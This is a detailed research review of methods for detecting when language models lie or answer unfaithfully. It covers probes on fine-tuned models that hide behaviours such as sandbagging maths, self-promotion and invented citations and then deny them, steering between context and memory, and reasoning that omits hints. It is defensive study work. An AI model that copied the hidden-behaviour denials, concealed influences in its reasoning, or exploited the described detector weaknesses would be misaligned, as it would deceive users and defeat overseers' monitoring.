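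A probe can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at low false-alarm rates. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but only 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. If 100 of 10,000 replies were lies, a detector that performed as the probe did at the 1 per cent rate would catch about 19 of them and raise 99 false alarms. The agents in this test were Gemini models, but the activations came from a GLM model that processed their transcripts, so the probe could not have been measuring the agents' own beliefs.

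*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the choice of system prompt used in training explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit because the probes were chosen after their results were known, but it still suggests that these probes detect several different properties that accompany deception.

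### Thirteen models trained to lie

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used prompts to make models lie. Cooney and colleagues wanted to know whether detectors also work on models that have learned to lie in training. They surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many used Llama 3.3 70B, which, even without such training, confessed to behaviours it did not have on 17.5 to 20 per cent of questions, compared with at most 2.5 per cent for two Qwen models.

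Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. Some secretly assumed that the user was a woman, and some that the user was a man. Others invented citations on AI safety, answered maths questions wrongly in English but not in other languages, steered users away from harming animals, promoted themselves, or flattered Anthropic researchers. To train each one, they wrote a prompt describing the behaviour, collected the base model's reasoning and replies to questions with that prompt in place, and fine-tuned the model on lightly edited versions with the prompt removed. The fine-tuned model discussed the behaviour in its reasoning but denied it when asked.

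They checked the beliefs in two ways. First, they discarded any reply whose reasoning didn't clearly show the belief. Such reasoning is weak evidence on its own, because the training data included it and a model could repeat it without using it. So they also set tasks unlike those in training, where the belief would affect the answer without being mentioned. For example, when asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, a model that took the user to be a woman wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending.

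On such tasks, the gender organisms acted on the assumed gender in 60 per cent of cases with Qwen 3.5 and 78 per cent with Qwen 3.6. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of new questions. These extra tests covered only six of the 13 organisms, so the evidence for the other seven comes from their reasoning.

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors.

- The chain-of-thought judge is another model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the reply and the reasoning, but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.
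- The Apollo probe is Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, retrained for each model.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied and reads the activation at its yes or no. Its training examples include lies that the model admits and lies that it denies.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie, then looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.

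The test of prompted lying used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, with 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest replies that a detector classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and balanced accuracy of 0.41 to 0.71.

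Some detectors followed the trend only loosely. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.93 on Qwen 3.5 27B but 0.73 on the more capable Kimi K2.6. Some of the judge's improvement is probably due to the models' written reasoning, since the judge scored only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and the older Gemma models, which do not produce a separate chain of thought.

Performance dropped sharply on the trained liars. The table gives median balanced accuracy in its first two columns of figures.

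| Detector | Prompted lying | Trained liars | AUROC on trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | – | 0.82 | – |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe has a balanced accuracy of about 0.52, which is what a detector would score if it correctly classified 99 per cent of honest replies but only 5 per cent of lies. Its AUROC of 0.75 shows that it still tended to rank lies above honest replies, so much of its failure came from the threshold. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the Did-You-Lie probe retained the most signal, but the two probes have the same AUROC, so the Did-You-Lie probe's advantage may come mainly from a threshold that transferred better.

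Fine-tuning also explains only part of the drop. Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender organisms' original prompts, so that it told the same lies without fine-tuning. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were still near chance in balanced accuracy, so they fail on this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline.

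The judge's 0.82 is partly an artefact of how Cooney and colleagues chose the lies. They kept only lies where the model's reasoning showed its hidden belief, and the judge read that same reasoning. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning shows the hidden belief in 60 of them. If the judge catches 54 of those 60 and none of the rest, it detects 54 per cent of all the lies, but 90 per cent once the other 40 are discarded. The result is little evidence of how well the judge detects lies that leave no trace in the reasoning.

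This problem is hard to avoid because proving that a model believes what it denies already requires detecting a lie, so researchers can build tests only from lies that some method can expose. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but may be useful as part of an audit.

### Larger probes on the same organisms

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to improve on these results with more training data and larger probes. Their data set has 163,016 conversations, and half contain a falsehood that contradicts the prompt or common knowledge. Their largest probe, a small transformer, combines activations from many words and six layers.

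They tested the probe on seven of the Institute's organisms. Each test compared false denials of the organism's own hidden goal with true denials of goals it didn't have. AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.94, and reached 1.00 on an eighth organism that they trained themselves. But at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the probe detected a median of only 40 per cent of the lies. It also had little advantage over asking the model whether it had been truthful and measuring its probabilities of admitting or denying the lie. Both methods had a median AUROC of 0.91. The researchers kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged, so these results, too, cover only lies with visible evidence.

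The eighth organism provides a cleaner comparison. It promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, only when the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. A denial that it promotes the company is therefore a lie to an enterprise customer but true for a free one. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the denials to enterprise customers and 2 per cent of those to free customers, so it can't have been reacting only to their wording.

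The 0.63 came from the maths organism. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has a hidden goal when it denies having one. In support of this, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but the argument is risky because it could be used to excuse any missed lie. Another tool, which answers questions about activations, scored 0.80 on the same replies, so the probe probably missed some of the available information.

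### What an instruction to lie changes

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when they lie. The models labelled statements "True" or "False" under a prompt that called for honest answers, a neutral prompt, or a deceptive prompt that called for incorrect answers. On plain affirmative statements, the deceptive prompt lowered Llama's accuracy from 97 to 10 per cent and Gemma's from 98 to 16. Mistral-7B still labelled 92 per cent correctly under the deceptive prompt.

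Long and colleagues trained a probe for each prompt and layer to predict the answer that the prompt called for. The probes worked under all three prompts, with the best results around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves the facts and reverses its answer in later layers. The probe results cannot establish this, because the required answer under the deceptive prompt is always the opposite of the truth. A probe that predicts one also predicts the other once its sign is reversed, so it would work equally well if the model had already replaced the truth with its false answer.

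Long and colleagues also averaged the strength of each SAE feature over all the statements in a data set. The averages were similar under the honest and neutral prompts but changed a lot under the deceptive one, especially between layers 10 and 16 in Llama. This does not show that truth features reversed, because averaging can hide a reversal. If a feature has a strength of 1 on true statements and 0 on false ones, and lying swaps the two, its average stays at 0.5 when half the statements are true. The change must come from something that differs on average between the prompts, perhaps the representation of the instruction itself. The researchers did not intervene on the features, so the features' effect on the answers is unknown.

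### When truth and the required answer coincide

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses a simple game to examine the confusion between truth and the required answer. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and flip for a rival.

| | Secret bit is 1 | Secret bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ally asks** | Truth 1, required answer 1 | Truth 0, required answer 0 |
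| **Rival asks** | Truth 1, required answer 0 | Truth 0, required answer 1 |

On ally trials, truth and the required answer always coincide, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A probe trained only on those trials receives the same labels whichever property the researcher has in mind, so nothing in its training can settle which one it reads. On rival trials the labels are opposites, and therefore

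AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

In rival trials, the required answer is the opposite of the true one, so a probe that ranks these trials exactly backwards by truth ranks them perfectly by required answer. A researcher who mistakes it for a truth probe could wrongly conclude that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game. Each prompt assigned new letters to the two bits, so the letter the model had to write didn't reveal the bit. The trained model lied on every rival trial. At the last layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, while probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, so the information was still in the activations. The directions of the two probes were about 58 degrees apart, so the mixed probe was not just the ally probe with its sign reversed.

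The comparison is limited because the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples and needed labelled lies, which may not exist for a model that nobody has caught lying. The probe may also have been reading a stored copy of the bit from the prompt. In a harder version, an instructed Gemma model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, and the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 but perfect by layer 24. This makes copying a less likely explanation. However, that model lied on only about half of the rival trials, and reward training failed to produce a reliable liar for this version.

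Two probes can also both do well on honest answers but differ greatly on other trials. In an instructed Llama model, Jayabahu compared a probe trained with the current prompt against one trained with a different prompt. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

To test whether the model uses the bit, Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations at the point where it answers. None of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful when the added vector was up to about 9 per cent of the typical activation's length, and at most two did when it was longer than the activation itself.

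Jayabahu points out a floor effect in this test. The model never answered rivals truthfully before steering, so the rate of truthful answers could only rise. The test also counted whichever letter was more probable as the answer, so it would have missed any steering that made the lie less probable but still more probable than the truth.

An instructed Gemma model sometimes told rivals the truth, so steering had more room to change its answers. When the bit was 1, steering with the mixed direction moved the share of truthful answers between 37 and 52 per cent. The ally direction, which was worse at detecting truth, moved it between 16 and 93 per cent. When the bit was 0, steering with the mixed direction never produced a truthful answer.

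Over most of the range, pushing the mixed direction towards 1 made the model answer 1 more often. If the push had made the model believe the bit was 1, and the model still lied to rivals, it should have answered 0 more often. It seems more likely that the push changed the answer directly, although Jayabahu holds that the experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

Ablation was also inconclusive. Removing the direction did not change the model's answers to allies, but a newly trained probe could still decode the bit perfectly, so the model could have kept using it.

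## Experiments that set a supplied text against stored knowledge

A supplied text can lead a model to answer falsely, as an instruction or a trained habit did in the tests on lying. Suppose a prompt reads "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?" A model that answers "London" has followed the text, while one that answers "Paris" has relied on what it learned in training. Researchers call this disagreement between the text and the model's stored knowledge a knowledge conflict.

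The false passage separates source faithfulness from truth, which a true passage cannot do.

| The passage says | Model answers "Paris" | Model answers "London" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | Faithful and true | Unfaithful and false |
| London | Unfaithful and true | Faithful and false |

A probe for truth and a probe for faithfulness should give the same readings when the supplied passage is true and opposite readings when it is false.

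A weakness of the design is that the question leaves unclear which answer the user wants. Most people who ask for the capital of France want the real one, so a model that answers "Paris" may have understood the passage and rejected it.

Whether a model follows the supplied text or its stored knowledge also depends on how well it has learned the fact. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 models a false sentence about either a capital city or the winner of an Olympic event. The table shows how often the models' answers followed the false sentence.

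| Model size | Capitals | Olympic winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 47.7% | 100% |
| 3 billion | 7.6% | 95.2% |
| 8 billion | 0.5% | 76.7% |

A probe could therefore predict which source a model will use just by detecting how familiar the subject is, which the features for known names also detect.

### Where a conflict becomes readable

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama3-8B questions with passages that either supported or contradicted the model's answer from memory. They trained a probe at each layer to distinguish the two kinds of prompt, using the activation at the last position before the answer. Accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8, and peaked at about 90 per cent near layer 14. In later layers, the outputs of the attention steps and MLPs were much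 less informative than the residual stream, so these layers probably add little new information about the conflict.

This signal comes before the answer, so at most it marks the conflict, not an unfaithful reply. It may not even be specific to conflicts, because when a passage contradicts what a model learned, the model probably also represents the passage as false, and the probe may be detecting that instead. Running an ordinary truth probe on the same prompts would help check this.

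A second probe used only the contradictory passages and predicted whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory. It improved up to layer 16, slightly later than the first. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model detects the conflict before it selects a source. The order of the two peaks is weak evidence for this, since the probes learned from different examples and a property can be easiest to read some layers after the model computes it.

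They also found that, between layers 20 and 30, the activations were more skewed when the model followed the passage than when it relied on stored knowledge, meaning that a few entries accounted for more of the total. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but the first is far more skewed. This difference might help predict which answer the model will give, but it doesn't explain how the model chose.

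### One number that sets reliance on the text

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for what controls a model's choice between a supplied passage and its stored knowledge. They added an instruction to each prompt, such as "Only listen to the context" or "Ignore the context", to specify which source the model should use. This gave them pairs of prompts that differ only in the instruction. They measured pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers correctly under both instructions. A model that always followed the passage would get half of the answers right but have a pair accuracy of 0.

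They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task and then searched for the control in three steps.

1. They copied the outputs of attention steps at the last word from a prompt with one instruction into a run with the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer.
2. They checked what those layers contribute. The passage's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24, so layers 12 to 16 seem to carry the choice of source, which later layers use to fetch an answer.
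3. They trained a direction u of length 1 at layer 16, so that exchanging only the part of the activation along u would exchange the answers.

The exchange replaces an activation h with

h′ = h + (u·h_other − u·h)u

where h_other comes from the prompt with the opposite instruction. Once they had u, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the component along u to a fixed value c:

h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu

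Setting the component along u to 6 makes the model use the passage, and setting it to −6 makes it use memory. In an invented example with u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the component of h along u is 2. Setting it to −6 changes h to (−2.8, −5.4) and leaves the component at right angles to u at −1. This method sets the component along u to the same value wherever it started, while ordinary steering shifts it by a fixed amount.

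The fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83 per cent with this one number and 95 per cent with the written instruction. The direction also worked in some related models.

- The ordinary instruct model, which had no training on the task, reached 73 per cent, far better than it did with written instructions.
- The base model scored 0 per cent without examples. With ten worked examples in the prompt, steering took it above both its own unsteered score and the steered fine-tuned model's.
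- In a fine-tuned version of the base model, the direction had relatively little effect.

Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each model family has its own direction, which carries over between versions of the model but not to other families.

The models also seem to use this direction when nobody intervenes on it. Versions of the model that did better at the task had a larger gap between their values along u under the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.908. This is good evidence that the direction encodes the choice between the supplied text and stored knowledge when an instruction states it.

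In an arithmetic version of the task, the passage either stated the answer outright, as in "(5 + 1)/2 = 7", or changed only one step, as in "5 + 1 = 8". The control was generally better at getting models to give the passage's answer in the first case, where they could copy it. Part of the direction's effect may therefore be to encourage copying.

### A direction that transfers between kinds of conflict

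Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a direction without any fine-tuning. They compared questions on their own with the same questions after a contradictory passage. To choose a layer, they averaged the activations at the end of each kind of prompt and took the layer where the two averages had the lowest cosine similarity, excluding the final layer. This was layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and 21 in Qwen3-8B. The direction is the difference between those averages,

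v = mean(question only) − mean(passage and question)

so steering with a positive α should favour memory, and with a negative α the passage.

They fitted the direction on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose passages contain a substituted answer, and applied it unchanged to other data. The table gives the share of Llama's answers that matched only the intended source.

| Test data | Memory, unsteered | Memory, steered | Passage, unsteered | Passage, steered |
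|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 33.7% | 56.8% | 49.4% | 55.5% |
| ParaConflict | 15.8% | 83.9% | 81.4% | 90.8% |
| MacNoise | 46.2% | 60.0% | 27.0% | 34.1% |
| MemoTrap | 66.7% | 75.4% | 30.0% | 53.3% |
| CounterFact | 35.7% | 38.9% | 60.0% | 60.7% |

The transfer to MemoTrap is notable because its conflicts are between a familiar phrase and an instruction, not about facts. For example, one prompt asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". On CounterFact, the direction had a large effect in Gemma but almost none in Llama.

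The direction may largely represent whether a passage is present, because only one side of the comparison includes one. Lou and colleagues checked this by building two more directions, one from passages that agreed with the model's memory and one from irrelevant passages. The cosine between any two of the three directions was between 0.87 and 0.90. The next table shows how many percentage points each direction added to the share of questions that Llama answered from memory.

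| Test data | Contradictory passages | Agreeing passages | Irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | +70.6 | +56.7 | +58.1 |
| MacNoise | +27.3 | +20.9 | +15.9 |
| MemoTrap | +17.0 | +4.6 | +8.2 |
| CounterFact | +18.4 | +10.1 | +13.1 |

Lou and colleagues correctly conclude that their direction captures more than general sensitivity to context, but on ParaConflict the direction derived from irrelevant passages produced 58 of the 71 percentage points gained. Conflict mattered more when they steered towards the passage. In that case, the direction derived from contradictory passages raised the ParaConflict score from 81.7 to 96.5 per cent, while the other two directions took it no higher than 84.4.

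Steering towards memory also lowered accuracy on MacNoise questions from 100 to 80.8 per cent when the prompt contained no passage. If steering changed only which source the model used, it should have had no effect there, because memory was the only source available. In some conflicts between passage and memory, steering failed to change the answer. When a passage put Antarctica's George V Coast in Africa, the model kept answering "Africa" even at the greatest steering strength tried.

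Lou and colleagues then tested the direction on longer tasks, where the model has to use retrieved documents, past conversations or rules. Llama's score rose from 62 to 82 on RGB, a test with deliberately false documents, which means the model repeated more falsehoods. Its scores on the other six tests rose by between 0.4 and 4.7 points.

These results are hard to interpret because the sign of α is inconsistent. The paper's examples of improved answers all used a positive α, which should favour memory. Yet in one example, the model switched from naming Joe Biden as the winner of the 2020 election to naming Donald Trump, as the documents did. Unless the sign convention changed between experiments, the formula doesn't explain these gains.

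### Python functions that no longer exist

Supplied text can conflict with stored knowledge in programming, because libraries change after a model's training ends. Bae and colleagues had Llama 3 models solve Python problems, then gave them the same problems again with a statement that Python had removed a function or operator used in the first solution. A new program counted as following the prompt if it avoided that function or operator.

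All three models mostly kept using features that the prompt said had been removed, although the two larger models complied more often than the smallest. They complied least when the prompt said that Python had dropped an operator, which is reasonable because such a claim is almost certainly false. When the prompt offered a replacement function with identical behaviour, the programs that followed the prompt were less likely to be correct.

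Bae and colleagues trained probes on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, then tested them on code, to see whether the same signal shows if a model used the supplied text or its stored knowledge. Accuracy stayed close to 50 per cent at most layers but reached 80.65 per cent in layers 18 to 21 of the 8-billion-parameter model. That is the best result from many layers, so it probably overstates the transfer somewhat. Bae and colleagues infer that models mostly encode the distinction separately for each domain, and that a more general encoding begins to appear as models grow.

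On code, steering the 8-billion-parameter model with the direction derived from ordinary questions changed which source the model used in only 12.6 per cent of cases. Bae and colleagues tested only one steering strength, so a higher one might have had more effect. Some of their success rates also come from very few prompts. For capitals, the larger model's rates of 20 per cent towards memory and 1 per cent towards the prompt are consistent with one success in 5 attempts and one in 95, respectively.

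### Attention heads that serve both sources

Earlier researchers had divided attention heads into "memory heads", which promote the stored answer, and "context heads", which promote the answer in the supplied text. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that this division does not hold when the kind of conflict changes. They asked Gemma-2b for capital cities after either one false sentence or a coherent false paragraph, and switched off one head at a time. They identified the four heads that most increased the probability of the false answer when switched off after the single sentence. Switching off two of these heads after the paragraph decreased that probability.

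| Head removed | Passage's answer, one sentence | Passage's answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Interventions also interfered with each other. With a false paragraph, removing the head whose removal helped most raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.03 to 0.12. Removing the top three heads raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. This is probably because switching off early heads changes the input to later heads, which then no longer behave as they did when tested alone.

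Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE (Just Run Twice) to avoid this. They use only four examples to select a few heads that have the desired effect in every kind of conflict. They then run the model once unchanged, saving those heads' outputs, and run it again with scaled copies of the saved outputs added. The table shows how often Gemma gave the true answer, averaged over six kinds of fact.

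| Method | No conflict | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Same approach with a single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

So the model could still produce the correct answer even when the paragraph had almost completely suppressed it.

Their theoretical analysis raises a possibility that matters for any claim about a single control. They describe a small two-layer model that can both recall facts and copy words from its prompt, using the same head for both. When the tasks conflict, the model gives the stored answer if

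e^C₁ × C₃ < e^C₂ × C₄

and the prompt's answer otherwise. C₁ and C₂ set how much attention the head pays to the word to be copied and to the subject of the fact, and C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it promotes each answer. With C₁ = 1, C₂ = 2, C₃ = 2 and C₄ = 1, the two sides are about 5.4 and 7.4, so memory wins. If C₃ rises to 3, the left side becomes about 8.2 and the prompt wins. Nothing in this model represents which source to trust, because the stronger answer simply wins.

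A real model could settle many conflicts in this way and still have a control that instructions can set. If later layers respond to such a control, one would even expect some heads to have two roles. Minder and colleagues suspect that layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B responds like this, fetching the stored answer or the passage's answer depending on the choice made earlier. JuICE therefore doesn't rule out a single control, but it gives reason to doubt that the control can be found in a fixed list of heads, or that one found with one-sentence conflicts works for all others. Lou and colleagues' results on ParaConflict, which uses coherent false paragraphs, suggest that their direction also works beyond one-sentence conflicts.

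### Detecting statements that the source does not support

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds documents and gives them to a model along with the user's question. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGLens, a detector for answers that contradict these documents or add unsupported details. RAGLens examines the answer itself, unlike the methods for controlling conflicts.

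The detector runs a model over the documents and the answer, then records how strongly each SAE feature is active on each word of the answer. It keeps only the highest value for each feature, then ranks the features by how much information they carry about whether the answer contains unsupported content.

Suppose that half of the answers contain unsupported content, and that a feature is active on 30 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. Knowing whether it is active provides about 0.05 bits of the 1 bit needed. Single features can therefore be weak evidence, and Xiong and colleagues keep the best 1,000. They combine them in an additive classifier:

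log-odds of unsupported content = β + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …

Each f is a curve learned from the data, so a feature's effect need not be proportional to its strength.

RAGLens uses an additive classifier, which, like a linear probe, can't itself compare a document with an answer, even if it fits a nonlinear curve to each feature. It must therefore rely either on features that already combine the document with the answer or on cues in the answer alone, such as a date that looks unreliable.

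The table compares its AUROC with those of three other methods on answers written by Llama 2 models. ReDeEP is an earlier detector that also uses internal signals.

| Detector | RAGTruth, 7B | Dolly, 7B | RAGTruth, 13B | Dolly, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLens | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.857 |
| ReDeEP | 0.746 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.842 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.711 | 0.650 | 0.803 | 0.709 |
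| Model's own estimate that its answer is true | 0.709 | 0.619 | 0.850 | 0.642 |

The SAE features matter less than this comparison suggests. When Xiong and colleagues replaced them with entries of the raw activations, the detector did about as well, provided it could use many entries. The SAE features had an advantage mainly when the detector could use only a few inputs.

The detectors transferred unevenly between datasets and tasks. With the 7B model, a detector trained on RAGTruth, which mixes several tasks, scored 0.802 on the summaries in AggreFact, close to the 0.833 scored by a detector trained on those summaries. A detector trained on AggreFact scored only 0.533 on RAGTruth. Within RAGTruth, training on summaries gave 0.825 on question answering, while training on descriptions of structured data gave 0.539 on summaries. Much of what the detector learns is therefore specific to a task.

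The best evidence that some features respond to the source comes from keeping the answer fixed and editing the document. Xiong and colleagues did this with a Llama-3.1-8B feature that they interpret as marking precise numbers the documents don't support. In one summary, the feature was active on the year in "January 1, 2021", where the article gave no year. The feature stayed active when they edited the article to say 2023, but its activity dropped when they edited the article to say 2021.

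Another answer gave 245–250°F as the "soft ball" stage for sugar, but the documents listed that range as the "firm ball" stage. The feature became much less active when Xiong and colleagues edited a document to agree with the answer, even though the edit made the document wrong about cooking. Removing the documents also reduced the feature's activity. So in this case the feature responded to whether the answer matched the documents, not whether it was true, as a signal for source faithfulness should. These are only a few case studies of one feature, on answers chosen because the feature was highly active on them.

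Xiong and colleagues also tried changing features while the model wrote. One Llama-3.1-8B feature is active just before unsupported numbers, such as after "at the age of" when the document gives no age. The model wrote "25" when this feature was set to 0, "30" at −20, and "an unspecified age" at 20. Strengthening a feature associated with unsupported claims made the answer more faithful, perhaps because the feature marks missing information or because it promotes words like "unspecified". Xiong and colleagues report no comparison with random features for these examples. Other features become active only after the model has made the error, too late to prevent it.

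For that reason, they corrected answers mainly by telling the model in writing that its answer contained unsupported content and asking for a revision. Human judges found such content in 32 of 45 original answers and 28 revised ones. When the feedback also listed the suspicious phrases, the number fell to 25. A comparison with feedback that listed random phrases would show how much of the further improvement came from the features.

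### Which of the two the studies found

Minder et al. and Lou et al. found internal controls over whether a model uses the supplied text or its stored knowledge, not a concept of faithfulness. Both read and change activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has answered. Suppose a researcher samples two answers to the prompt about France and London and gets "London" once and "Paris" once. Only "London" is faithful, but the activation at the end of the prompt was identical in both runs, so no direction there could distinguish the two answers, although it could make one of them more likely.

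The feature for unsupported numbers comes closer to a concept of faithfulness, because it is active on the words of the answer and responds when only the document changes. But it covers only one kind of error, and Xiong and colleagues didn't show that the model uses it to check what it writes.

The knowledge-conflict design could be a harder test of RAGLens. After a passage that says London is the capital of France, the detector should accept "London" and flag "Paris". If it did the reverse, it would be detecting falsehood rather than unfaithfulness to the passage.

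## Experiments with hints the model does not mention

Researchers put false passages in prompts to test whether a model's answer follows its source, and hints to test whether its written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a user asks which planet has the most mass: (A) Saturn, (B) Jupiter, (C) Neptune or (D) Uranus. The model answers B. A researcher then repeats the question and adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. There are four possible outcomes.

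| | Reasoning mentions the professor | Reasoning doesn't mention the professor |
|---|---|---|
| **Hint changes the answer** | Answers A and defers openly to the professor | Answers A and gives only reasons about planets |
| **Hint doesn't change the answer** | Answers B and notes that the professor is wrong | Answers B as before |

The top-right outcome is hidden hint use. One example is the copying model, which used an answer key without saying so. Its hint was correct, but researchers usually plant wrong hints, because a model that gives a correct answer may have found it without help.

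Researchers can't directly observe whether a hint changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) counts a hint as used if the model gives the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) counts the hint as used whenever the model gives the hinted answer, even if it would have given that answer anyway.

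Their data suggest this adds only a modest error. On GPQA, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, their two Gemma models were wrong about 85 per cent of the time and chose the hinted option about 68 per cent of the time. That leaves 17 per cent for the other two wrong options, or about 8.5 per cent each. If the models also chose the hinted option through ordinary mistakes about 8.5 per cent of the time, about one in eight of the apparent uses of the hint was a coincidence.

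### How often models mention the hint

The best-known rates come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues (2025). According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

Young repeated the design with 12 open-weight models available in early 2026 and collected 10,276 answers in which the model had switched to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained telltale phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and sent the remaining cases to three other models. The table shows six of the 12 models.

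| Model | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by the second method | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | +30.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | +20.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | +10.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | +7.7 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | −2.6 |

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate is nearly twice the one Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier test, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Each rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, hint and judge.

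The choice of judge even changes which hints models seem to acknowledge least. When Claude was the judge, models acknowledged a professor's opinion 53.9 per cent of the time and an answer stolen from a database 79.4 per cent of the time. The second method gave 97.3 per cent for the professor's opinion, the highest rate for any hint. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), argues that such gaps reflect a difference in what is measured rather than measurement error, because matching words detects whether the reasoning mentions the hint, not whether it relies on it. For example, reasoning can mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds.

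Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words suggesting that the hint had influenced the model. These words appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93 per cent of the reasoning and none of the final answers. Young infers that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that multiple-choice answers are short and the models were not asked to list what influenced them.

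Experiments that use wrong hints may also overstate how often models acknowledge hints. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

### When the hint works through the reasoning

Reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave hints to three small models and found that when the models switched answers, they failed to mention the hint at least 80 per cent of the time. They then tested the reasoning behind these answers in two other ways. One test replaces the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. The other trains the model to forget individual reasoning steps and checks whether its answer changes when it responds without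 writing any reasoning. In some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful reasoning passed one of these tests.

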